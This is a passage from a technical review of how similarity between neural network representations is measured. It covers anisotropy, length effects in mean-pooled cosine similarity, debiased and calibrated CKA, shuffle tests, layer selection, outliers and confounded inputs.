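Anisotropy does not seem to come from language itself. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found it in transformers that read characters, process speech or classify images, though a few image models had little. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested, which use an older architecture, had almost none. Even an untrained transformer layer made its inputs slightly more similar. Differences in raw cosines between a transformer and a convolutional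 network could therefore reflect their architectures more than what they learned. In some models, mostly for speech and vision, anisotropy did not track the length of the average vector, so a single offset cannot explain every case.

### Averaging over tokens

To get one vector per text, researchers often average its token vectors. *LinguaMap* (2026) compares translated prompts this way and describes the resulting cosine similarity as robust even when languages split the same content into very different numbers of tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show why it may not be robust to those differences.

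Averaging leaves the offset intact but shrinks the noise, because the noise in different tokens partly cancels out. With n independent tokens, the squared length of the noise falls by a factor of n. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\bar x,\bar y)]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\;\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

where d is the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each. The ratio $\rho$ is r for a single token. With 4,096 dimensions, an offset of length 10 and noise with a variance of 1, $\rho$ is 40.96. Two texts of 100 tokens each then have an expected cosine of 0.71, while a text of 100 tokens and one of 30 have 0.55. Two single tokens would have only 0.02.

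The formula roughly accounts for the mushroom example. If random tokens in GPT-2 have a cosine of 0.6, $\rho$ is about 0.67, and two unrelated ten-token sentences should score about 0.94. The observed scores were higher, perhaps because each average included a first token, and first tokens have almost identical activations.

These settings, from Mitra and Kumar's simulation, describe a weak offset. The noise has length 64, over six times the length of the offset, although their model assumes that the offset is much longer than the noise. With a strong offset, the effect of length is tiny in absolute terms. If random tokens have a cosine of 0.8, the two comparisons above give 0.998 and 0.995. But if all the scores lie very close to 1, a difference of 0.003 can still account for much of the variation between them.

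Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they computed "Python proximity", the Python solution's similarity to the other three minus their similarity to one another. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this score. Syntax depth and the share of tokens in common explained almost no additional variance. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between sentences and their translations for 442 English–French pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs.

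These results are good evidence that length affects the scores. Diera and colleagues also found, in other data, that pairs of programming languages with larger differences in length had lower similarity in their three code models. When they compared each programming language with English descriptions of the problems, the rank correlation between similarity and average code length reached 0.96 in one model.

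But Python's short solutions should make it look more distant from other languages, not closer as Mitra and Kumar argue. By their own formula, a shorter text has a lower expected cosine with everything else. Their regression is consistent with this, since Python proximity rises as the lengths become more equal. Correcting for length would then make Python look more central, if anything.

They make a similar slip in explaining their result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Averaging over tokens produced almost no length effect in CLIP, which they attribute to weak anisotropy making $\rho$ small. Weak anisotropy makes $\rho$ large, because the offset is in the denominator. The formula does predict small effects when $\rho$ is very large, since all the cosines are then close to 0, but they did not measure whether CLIP's $\rho$ is that large.

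#### Did CKA remove the problem?

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosine similarity with CKA. On the programming problems, switching from cosine to CKA in CodeLlama-7B reduced the variance explained by length and the other two factors from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37. On the translations, length explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA. The average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which Mitra and Kumar take as a sign that the model represents the languages similarly.

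This conclusion is open to doubt because the paper prints the CKA formula without centring. It also says that CKA ignores the offset because it is invariant to all invertible linear maps. CKA doesn't have that invariance, since stretching one axis of the four-point example in the previous section lowered it to 0.71, and adding an offset isn't a linear map in any case. The paper later says that CKA is not invariant to shifts, which is true of the printed formula but would defeat the purpose of using CKA. If the calculations used that formula, values such as 0.9997 could be almost entirely due to the offset, like the 0.9999 for two unrelated properties above.

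Centring might not make the result reliable either. The calculation used only tokens that appeared in both texts, such as names and punctuation, and some sentence pairs may have contributed as few as three. With so few points in thousands of dimensions, even centred CKA can be close to 1 for unrelated activations. The shared tokens also have the same starting vector in both languages, so their spelling alone should produce some similarity.

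Mitra and Kumar present their findings as a challenge to earlier work on multilingual and code models, but some of that work used other methods. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, relied mainly on decoding intermediate activations into words and on interventions. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) did compare activations, but it did not find Python to be central. Diera and colleagues report that Python was the least aligned with the other languages in that study.

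### What each correction can remove by mistake

The simplest correction is to subtract the average activation at each layer before computing cosines. Godey and colleagues cite a finding by Biś and colleagues that this subtraction makes language models' activations point almost evenly in all directions. However, the average also contains whatever the chosen inputs have in common. If all thousand sentences are about animals, subtracting the average removes the part of the activation that marks them as being about animals, so later comparisons can't show whether two models share it.

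When the two sets come from different languages or models, researchers also have to decide whether to subtract one joint average or a separate average for each set. Suppose X is (10, a) as before and Y is (−10, a). Subtracting separate averages gives a paired cosine of 1, while subtracting the joint average leaves it at −0.98. Separate centring is appropriate for testing whether the inputs are arranged the same way in both sets. But later layers receive the activations with their offsets intact, so separate centring can hide a difference that affects what those layers do.

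The offset may be useful to the model. Godey and colleagues added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. Lengthening this vector made the layer's attention sharper, meaning that each token drew on fewer others. During BERT's training, attention sharpened while the average vectors that control it grew along similar or opposite directions. Removing the offset can therefore discard something the model uses, though these results don't show that the offset represents any concept.

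#### Subtracting a baseline

Ethayarajh left the activations as they were and subtracted the average cosine of random pairs at each layer from the similarity scores. If a word's activations in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words in the same layer average 0.99, the word's activations are less similar to each other than those of unrelated words, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that they are nearly identical.

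Subtraction has a less obvious drawback. Suppose that matching inputs, such as translations, share half of their noise energy at every depth. Their expected cosine is then (1 + 0.5r)/(1 + r). With the same three values of r as before, the scores are:

| Depth | r | Unrelated pairs | Matching pairs | Difference | Matching pairs after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
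| Middle | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Late | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The true amount of sharing is constant, but the raw score peaks in the middle. The subtracted score dips there because a strong offset leaves less room between the baseline and 1. Dividing the difference by one minus the baseline restores the correct value of 0.5 at each depth. Wu and colleagues found a peak in the similarity of translated sentences after subtracting the similarity of unrelated ones. If the offset in their models was strongest in the middle layers, subtraction would have reduced any peak there, and the one they found would be stronger evidence than it seems.

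The spread of the baseline matters as well as its average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looked for cases in Llama where one layer's update partly reverses the previous layer's. Updates from neighbouring layers on different tokens had an average cosine of about −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The researchers therefore counted only cosines below −0.1, about three standard deviations from the average. The same cut-off would be useless for the residual stream, where unrelated pairs can average 0.9.

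#### Dominant dimensions

Centring subtracts each dimension's average but leaves its variance unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three dimensions still determined which pairs looked similar in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after centring. Standardisation, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked better. To test this, they compared the models' cosines with human ratings of word similarity. With raw cosines, the final layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly. After standardisation, later layers matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle layers, so the middle layers' apparent advantage had come largely from the measure.

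Standardisation gives every dimension equal weight, including those that contain almost nothing but noise. Its effect also depends on the choice of axes. If a rotation spread one dominant direction over hundreds of coordinates, rescaling those coordinates would no longer isolate it.

An alternative is to remove the largest principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven components usually helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing components can also delete the concept under study. In the earlier example of 500 animal sentences in one tight cluster and 500 other sentences in another, the largest component is the difference between the clusters, so removing it would completely remove the concept "is an animal".

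Leaving the large components in can be just as misleading. In the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models and the larger BLOOM models, Holmström and colleagues found that two components accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where one measure of sharing peaked. Probes could not identify a token's language from these two components, but were 96% to 99% accurate when using only the remaining directions. CKA weights directions by their variance, so even with centring it would have mostly compared the two large components and missed the difference between languages. Subtracting the mean changed a measure based on nearest neighbours by only 0.003 on average. It is therefore worth reporting scores with and without the largest components, and using a probe to check which directions carry the concept.

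#### Length

Centring removes the effect of length on unrelated texts, at least in the simple model, because their expected cosine is then 0 at any length. For matching texts, the similarity that remains reflects shared content, but its size still depends on length. If two translations share a content vector c that is present in every token, the formula from Mitra and Kumar still applies after centring, with c in place of $\mu$. If c has length 10 and the noise is the same as before, two 100-token texts would again score 0.71, and a 100-token text and a 30-token one would score 0.55.

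Diera and colleagues used both controls. They centred the activations and kept only programs between 200 and 800 characters long, which reduced the largest ratio between languages' average lengths from about six to 1.6. With these controls, no programming language was consistently at the centre in all three models. But the length limits favoured unusually long Python programs and unusually short Rust ones, which may not represent either language well. Character counts are also only a rough guide to the number of tokens that go into the average. Matching on token counts would follow the formula more closely, but it would still exclude the typical programs of languages that need more tokens to express the same thing.

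## Setting a chance level and correcting for the choice of the best layer

Two matrices of random numbers, each with a thousand rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.8. Centring doesn't prevent this, because random numbers have no shared offset to remove. A similarity score therefore needs to be compared with a chance level, the score that the same procedure gives when the two matrices are unrelated.

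### Why unrelated activations score above zero

Suppose X and Y each contain n inputs with d dimensions, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. CKA compares K, the table of dot products between inputs in X, with L, the same table for Y. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of d squares, so every diagonal entry is about d in both tables. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of d terms that are as often negative as positive, so it averages zero, and its square averages d.

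In the numerator of CKA, $\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$, the n diagonal entries contribute d² each and the rest cancel out on average. In the denominator, the diagonal entries again contribute d² each, but the roughly n² other entries also contribute d each. So

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

The score is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.8 when d is four times n. It is high because every input resembles itself in any representation, and CKA counts this as agreement.

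The inflation also hides real differences. If the true CKA (the value with unlimited inputs) is 0.25, the same calculation gives (d/n + 0.25)/(d/n + 1). When d is four times n, this is 0.85, only 0.05 above the score for noise. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation by Smilde and colleagues with the same problem. The RV coefficient, which is the same as linear CKA, rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between two matrices increased from zero.

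The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If X and Y are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in X has a k/(n−1) probability of also being among its k neighbours in Y. The expected score is therefore k/(n−1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their nominal width overstates the chance level of CKA. Josse and Holmes give the exact average over all shuffles of one side's rows:

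$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_X\beta_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \beta=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the i-th principal component, and $\beta$ is the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if the variance is equal in all d directions. At the layers where Holmström and colleagues found that two components held 98% of the variance, $\beta$ is at most 2.1. With a thousand inputs, the chance level for two such layers is about 0.002. Standardising the dimensions or removing the largest components can raise the chance level considerably, so researchers should recompute it after each correction.

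The effective number of dimensions can also change with depth, and this alone can create a peak in the similarity score. If two models both have 20 effective dimensions in the early layers, 200 in the middle and 20 at the end, the chance levels with a thousand inputs are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.02.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found a trend of this kind when they compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. CKA rose through the layers of both networks, even after they shuffled the brain responses to break the match with the images.

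### Debiased CKA and its limits

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to leave it out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each table to zero and adjusts the centring to match. For i ≠ j, the new entries are

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

The score is the cosine between the two corrected tables, and it can be negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their paper, using an earlier estimator by Song and colleagues.

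Murphy and colleagues tested debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, from roughly 0.07 to 0.7 according to an approximation they quote. In fMRI recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA was positive only when the responses matched the images. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. However, the scores were small, and debiased CKA found no similarity in MEG recordings.

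Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that even debiased CKA is slightly biased, because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates. Recording only some of the dimensions causes a larger error. By their formula, two perfectly aligned brain areas with 300 effective dimensions would have a debiased CKA of about 0.4 if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. This matters less for language models, because researchers can record every dimension of a layer.

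Debiasing also sets only the average chance score to zero. It doesn't show how far above zero an unrelated pair might score by luck, and luck matters more when a researcher computes many scores and reports the best.

### Why the best of many layer pairs looks good

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the models are unrelated, each pair's score varies around its chance level, and the maximum picks out the luckiest pair. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if every score has the same average $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, then

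$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where M is the number of pairs and $\sigma$ bounds how quickly high scores become rare. The bound holds even if the scores are correlated, as they are when neighbouring layers inherit the same residual stream. Correlation reduces the effective number of comparisons, but deeper models still tend to have higher maxima.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the number of inputs. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact First Moments of the RV Coefficient by Invariant Orthogonal Integration*, derives the variance of the score when one set of activations is randomly rotated relative to the other:

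$$\text{Var}=\frac{2\,(n-1-\beta_X)(n-1-\beta_Y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}$$

For Gaussian data with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The maximum of 1,024 independent scores is typically about three standard deviations above the average, or about 0.502. With 50 inputs and two effective dimensions on each side, the average is 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.027. The maximum would then be about 0.13, or higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. Choosing the best layer is therefore a serious problem in small studies, but width can inflate scores even with a thousand inputs.

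### Calibrating the score that is reported

Gröger and colleagues handle both problems by shuffling. Their method works with any similarity measure and applies to whatever number the researcher intends to report. For the maximum over layer pairs, the steps are:

1. Compute the score of every layer pair and take the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of model B, so that row 1 of model A might now face row 570 of model B. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers.
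3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new shuffle each time. The paper uses 200 to 500 shuffles.
5. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 values.
6. Rescale the observed maximum so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

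$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

7. Report this together with the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by K + 1.

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between layers of the same model. Shuffling each layer separately would treat the layers as more independent than they are, which would usually set the threshold too high.

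In the earlier Gaussian example, the observed score was 0.85 and the chance level was 0.8. If the threshold is also close to 0.8, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, which is the true value. A calibrated score of 0 means the data don't show a relationship, but with few inputs, a real but weak relationship could easily score 0.

#### The synthetic tests

To test the correction for width, Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, drawn from normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw scores on most measures rose with width, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. No more than about 5% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold, as intended. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. Calibrated CKA scores closely matched debiased CKA scores. Thresholds were stable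 after about 50 shuffles, but the calibrated scores took 100 to 200 to stabilize.

A test of the correction for layer choice used pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer contained independent Gaussian noise, with eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The maximum raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not.

They also tried calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum. This still gave higher scores for deeper models, because about 5% of unrelated pairs pass their own threshold by chance. Two models with two layers each have four pairs, and the probability that at least one passes is about 19% if the pairs are independent. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, of which about 800 would pass, and the final score is the highest of these. Taking the maximum within each shuffle avoids this problem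 because the threshold then comes from maxima over the same number of pairs.

These tests show that the method works when nothing is shared. But the artificial layers were independent of one another, so the raw maximum probably rose more than it would in a real transformer with the same number of layers and inputs.

### Stricter comparisons

A shuffle test can reject the hypothesis that two sets of activations are unrelated. Any two competent models will pass this test if they receive the same inputs, as did all 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested. But shuffling breaks every link between the two sets at once. When a researcher shuffles translated sentences, a short sentence about football may be paired with a long one about tax law. The original pairs then score higher than the shuffled ones even if the models share only information about length, topic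 or the spelling of names. Passing the test is about as likely under those explanations as under a shared concept, so it does little to distinguish between them.

A restricted shuffle is more informative. The researcher groups the inputs by topic or length and shuffles only within each group. Shuffled pairs then still match on topic or length, so any similarity above the new threshold must come from something else.

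The two models in the earlier example both separate 500 animal sentences from 500 others but agree on nothing within either cluster, so their mKNN is about 0.02. An ordinary shuffle has an expected score of 10/999, or about 0.01, so the models would probably pass a test against it. A shuffle within each cluster has an expected score of 10/499, or about 0.02, which is no lower than the models' own score. The models share the distinction between animals and everything else, but there is no evidence that they share anything finer.

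The groups shouldn't be too small. On average, one input per group keeps its original partner, so with groups of two, half of the supposedly unrelated pairs are still correct.

Another reason to use restricted shuffles, which Gröger and colleagues recommend, is that inputs may not be independent. If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each of 100 sentences, it has closer to 100 independent inputs than 1,000. An ordinary shuffle separates the paraphrases, which can make the threshold too low, so a restricted shuffle moves each set of paraphrases as a whole.

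#### Untrained networks

Comparing untrained copies of the models, with the same architectures and inputs but random weights, shows how much similarity exists before any learning. This similarity can be high. Chun and colleagues analyse two independent random linear maps applied to the same Gaussian inputs. Each map approximately preserves the arrangement of the inputs if it has enough outputs. By their formula, maps with 4,096 outputs and 300-dimensional inputs would have a debiased CKA of about 0.93.

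Gröger and colleagues ran a similar test with random linear maps and small random networks, and reported calibrated scores of zero at every width. They conclude that shared inputs alone don't produce real similarity. Their result is hard to reconcile with Chun and colleagues' result unless the inputs had many more dimensions than the outputs. Researchers should therefore measure the similarity of untrained networks directly rather than assume that a shuffle accounts for it.

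The untrained score is a useful reference, but subtracting it can be misleading. Before training, both networks inherit an arrangement from the inputs, and training may replace it with a new one that they share only partly. Usama and Chang's trained models may therefore still have learned something in common, despite their lower scores.

#### Matched unrelated pairs

Matching inputs one by one allows a more specific test. For each English sentence, the researcher finds a French sentence that has a different meaning but the same topic, a similar number of tokens and as many names in common with the English as the true translation has. The researcher then checks whether the true translations are more similar to the English sentences than these matched sentences are. This baseline is stricter than the unrelated sentences that Wu and colleagues used, so a remaining difference would be better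 evidence of shared meaning. It would rule out only the matched properties as other explanations.

### How certain is the peak's position?

A high calibrated maximum shows that some pair of layers is more similar than chance, but not which layers are most similar. Step 6 applies one threshold to the maximum, so it cannot move the peak. If the chance level varies with depth, the researcher also needs to correct each layer's score before looking for the peak. One way is to subtract the layer's average chance score, $c$, and divide by $1-c$. The researcher can then use the same shuffles to calibrate the maximum of the corrected scores, as long as they correct the scores from each shuffle in the same way.

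The peak may also move with the choice of inputs. To estimate how much, researchers can draw many random halves of the inputs, compute the whole profile on each half and record the best layer. If the middle 95% of these results run from layer 11 to layer 17, that interval describes the finding better than "layer 14" does. Half-samples of a simple average vary about as much around the full-sample value as that value varies around the truth, but for the position of a peak the interval is only approximate. Uncorrected CKA is unsuitable for this procedure because halving the number of inputs raises its chance level.

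The usual bootstrap draws inputs with replacement, which inflates mKNN because an input drawn twice is its own nearest neighbour in both sets. Repeated inputs also put self-similarities outside the diagonal of K and L, where debiased CKA doesn't remove them. Sampling without replacement avoids both problems. If the inputs come in groups, such as paraphrases, each group should stay together.

The peak also needs a direct comparison with its neighbours. In *Semantic Convergence*, the best pair of layers scored only 0.02 higher than the highest-scoring neighbouring pair. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the difference between the scores varies. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across samples, but the two scores have a correlation of 0.95 because the layers share most of their content. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so a gap of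 0.02 is more than three times as large. Separate error bars for the two scores would overlap and hide this.

Choosing the peak and measuring its lead on the same inputs exaggerates the lead, because the top layer scored highest partly by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one half of the inputs and measuring its lead on the other. If several layers are statistically indistinguishable from the best one, it is more accurate to report a plateau and list them all. These intervals do not account for a change of similarity measure, which can also move the peak, as it did in *Semantic Convergence*.

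## Choosing the inputs: outliers, categories and confounds

Resampling shows how much a similarity score varies between draws from one collection of inputs. A different collection can change the score far more, because the score depends on the inputs as well as the two representations. A report that two models have a CKA of 0.9 is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs.

Suppose two representations share one direction with a variance of 100. Each also has ten directions with a variance of 1, and these are uncorrelated between the two. The representations disagree on ten directions out of eleven, but linear CKA, which weights directions by their variance, is

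$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+10\cdot 1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}010}\approx 0.999$$

The variance of 100 depends on the inputs as well as the models. If the shared direction separates animals from vehicles, its variance will be large when half the inputs are animals and half are vehicles, but small when they are all pictures of dogs. With a variance of s in the shared direction, the same two models have a CKA of s²/(s² + 10), which is 0.91 for s = 10, 0.47 for s = 3 and 0.09 for s = 1.

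Differences in variance can also hide agreement between representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that an invertible linear map turns into each other, but whose CKA is only 2M/(M² + 1). Two representations also have this CKA if they share the same two directions, but the variances along them are M and 1 in the first representation and 1 and M in the second. For M = 100, CKA is 0.02. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding strong, irrelevant noise in extra dimensions to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where k is the number of dimensions they share and P is the number of inputs. That is about 0.1 for ten dimensions and a thousand inputs.

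### Moving one input, or one class

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much a few inputs can change the score. They took a centred set of activations X, copied it, and moved some of the copy's activations a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\beta_X}$$

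where ρ is the share of inputs left in place, $m_S$ is their average activation in X, and $\beta_X$ is the effective number of dimensions from the previous section.

Shifting the whole set doesn't change CKA, so moving one input's activation has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. The formula therefore applies with ρ = 1/n. For a thousand inputs, 20 effective dimensions and an outlier whose original activation had a typical length, CKA approaches 0.0045 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 999 activations are identical in both sets.

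The input has to move a long way for this to happen. Suppose the variance is equal in all 20 dimensions and the input moves within them, at right angles to its original activation. Moving it ten times the length of a typical activation lowers CKA to 0.85, thirty times to 0.23, and a hundred times to 0.03.

A much smaller shift lowers CKA when a whole class moves. Suppose half the inputs are animals, and the first of the 20 coordinates is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else. If the researcher moves all the animals ten standard deviations along the second coordinate, CKA falls to 0.37, and moving them further would bring it down to 0.22. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate still gives the same answers with the same margins. Davari and colleagues point out that such a move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move.

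They also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA while barely changing a network's outputs. According to Klabunde and colleagues, it can modify several layers at once to give them CKA scores chosen in advance. A similarity profile can therefore change shape substantially with almost no change in the network's behaviour.

Whether this is a fault in CKA depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that two representations have the same geometry, a low score after a class has moved is correct, because the distances between inputs have changed. The same score would be misleading as evidence that information is missing or that a probe would need refitting. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a similarity measure based on "latent functional maps", which stays stable under shifts that keep classes linearly separable. This stability makes it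 better suited to questions about classification but less useful for detecting a change in distances. The map also shows which inputs the shift affected.

### A block of layers and a blue background

Outliers can also arise without an adversary. In large image networks, a long run of consecutive layers often has very high CKA scores, which appear as a block in a heatmap of all layer pairs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small number of images, so a block doesn't by itself show that the layers all hold the same concepts.

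They studied ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, trained on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Inside a block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance. Most images had small values along this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another.

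To check that the colour was responsible, the researchers filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network that responded to blue responded much less to white, and the other network did the reverse.

Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison made the block disappear in all three training runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block had depended on how a few images affected the score. The layers did share a strong response to a background colour, but the block was poor evidence of how they represented the other images.

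Dominant images can also make separate networks look less similar. Because each run had its own dominant images, the layers inside the blocks differed greatly between runs. Training methods that reduced or removed the blocks also made the runs more similar. One of these methods penalised the first component when it explained more than 20% of the variance, without reducing accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image datasets and caution that language models need separate study. First tokens are an obvious place to look because their activations in GPT-2 are nearly identical. A dataset that mixes a few first tokens with many later ones could have the same problem.

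### Similar geometry from different features

Even without outliers, the inputs can be misleading if they contain a confound, a property that varies together with the one the researcher cares about. Suppose one system encodes only how shiny objects are and another encodes only their shape. If objects that are similar in shininess are also similar in shape, as glossy balloons and light bulbs are, both systems will arrange the objects in the same way.

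Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) gave this example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* and then built systems with this property. They trained an image network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between its activations for the ten classes. They chose ten positions in the image plane, one per class, so that the distances between positions correlated with the distances between classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to each image at its class's position and trained a second network on the altered images.

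The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and close to chance without it. The first network's accuracy was the same either way. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. On images without the pixel, the score was low. It was also much lower for networks trained with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances.

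The researchers obtained similar results with brain recordings. They used images from an experiment on macaques to train networks to rely on a small patch, whose positions reflected the geometry of the animals' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. These networks matched the cortex as closely as networks trained on ordinary images did.

In these experiments, the researchers had copied the target geometry into the images, but their last study used only the category hierarchy. They placed the pixels for animate things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. A network trained on these pixels matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. The match was significantly weaker when the pixel positions were random.

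Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are probable, not just possible. Their experiments show more firmly that such mistakes are possible, because the researchers planted every confound themselves and acknowledge that they can't tell whether confounds explain existing results. Their last study does make that explanation more plausible, because colour, texture and many other properties could follow the same hierarchy as the categories. Six categories also have only 15 pairwise distances, so a system that gets the broad grouping right may match much of the geometry.

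Some philosophers hold that the content of a representation consists entirely of its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, the pixel network and the normal network do represent the altered images alike. But they would no longer represent the images alike if the pixels were removed, so even on this view, there is no reason to expect the similarity to hold for other inputs.

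### Subtracting the similarity already in the inputs

Even untrained networks can look alike, because they inherit an arrangement from their inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this effect with a regression. They compute a table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table K:

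$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They then compute CKA from the corrected tables, after an adjustment that removes their negative eigenvalues.

In their first example, the researchers made two random networks by adding a large amount of noise to every weight of a trained ResNet. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of a pretrained network and a further-trained version of it had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Twenty images are very few, but a larger test gave a similar result. At the fourth of eight stages in the network, ordinary CKA distinguished either none or 28% of 50 trained pairs from random ones, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. Corrected CKA distinguished all 50. In later stages, neither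 version distinguished more than a few pairs.

The correction also made a difference for text. The researchers gave a multilingual language model further training in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected data that differed more from English to change the model more. The rank correlation between data similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. This is encouraging, although the test used only four languages and assumed that the expected pattern was correct.

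The regression can remove too much when the concept is visible in the inputs. Suppose each network's table has a part that reflects the concept, which both networks share, and an unrelated part of equal size. The score is then 0.5. If the concept's part has a correlation of 0.9 with the input table, the regression removes 81% of its squared size, leaving 0.19. The score falls to 0.19/1.19, or 0.16, although both networks encode the concept as before. A low corrected score can therefore mean that the concept was easy to see in the inputs.

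Correcting for input similarity can also remove too little. Cui and colleagues assume that the input similarities have a simple additive effect on each table, which becomes less plausible in deeper layers. In those layers, they tried subtracting the previous layer's similarities, which helped to distinguish trained networks from random ones. But they warn that this discards what earlier layers have computed. In a transformer, the residual stream carries most of that forward, so this subtraction could remove a concept from every layer after the one that first computed it.

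### Dogs, cars and the choice of dataset

Broad categories can dominate a score, as the shared direction did in the opening example. The Re-Align (2026) workshop challenge let entrants test this on 141 vision models. Entrants could either choose 20 models with the highest average CKA or find 1,000 images on which the models' CKA was as low as possible.

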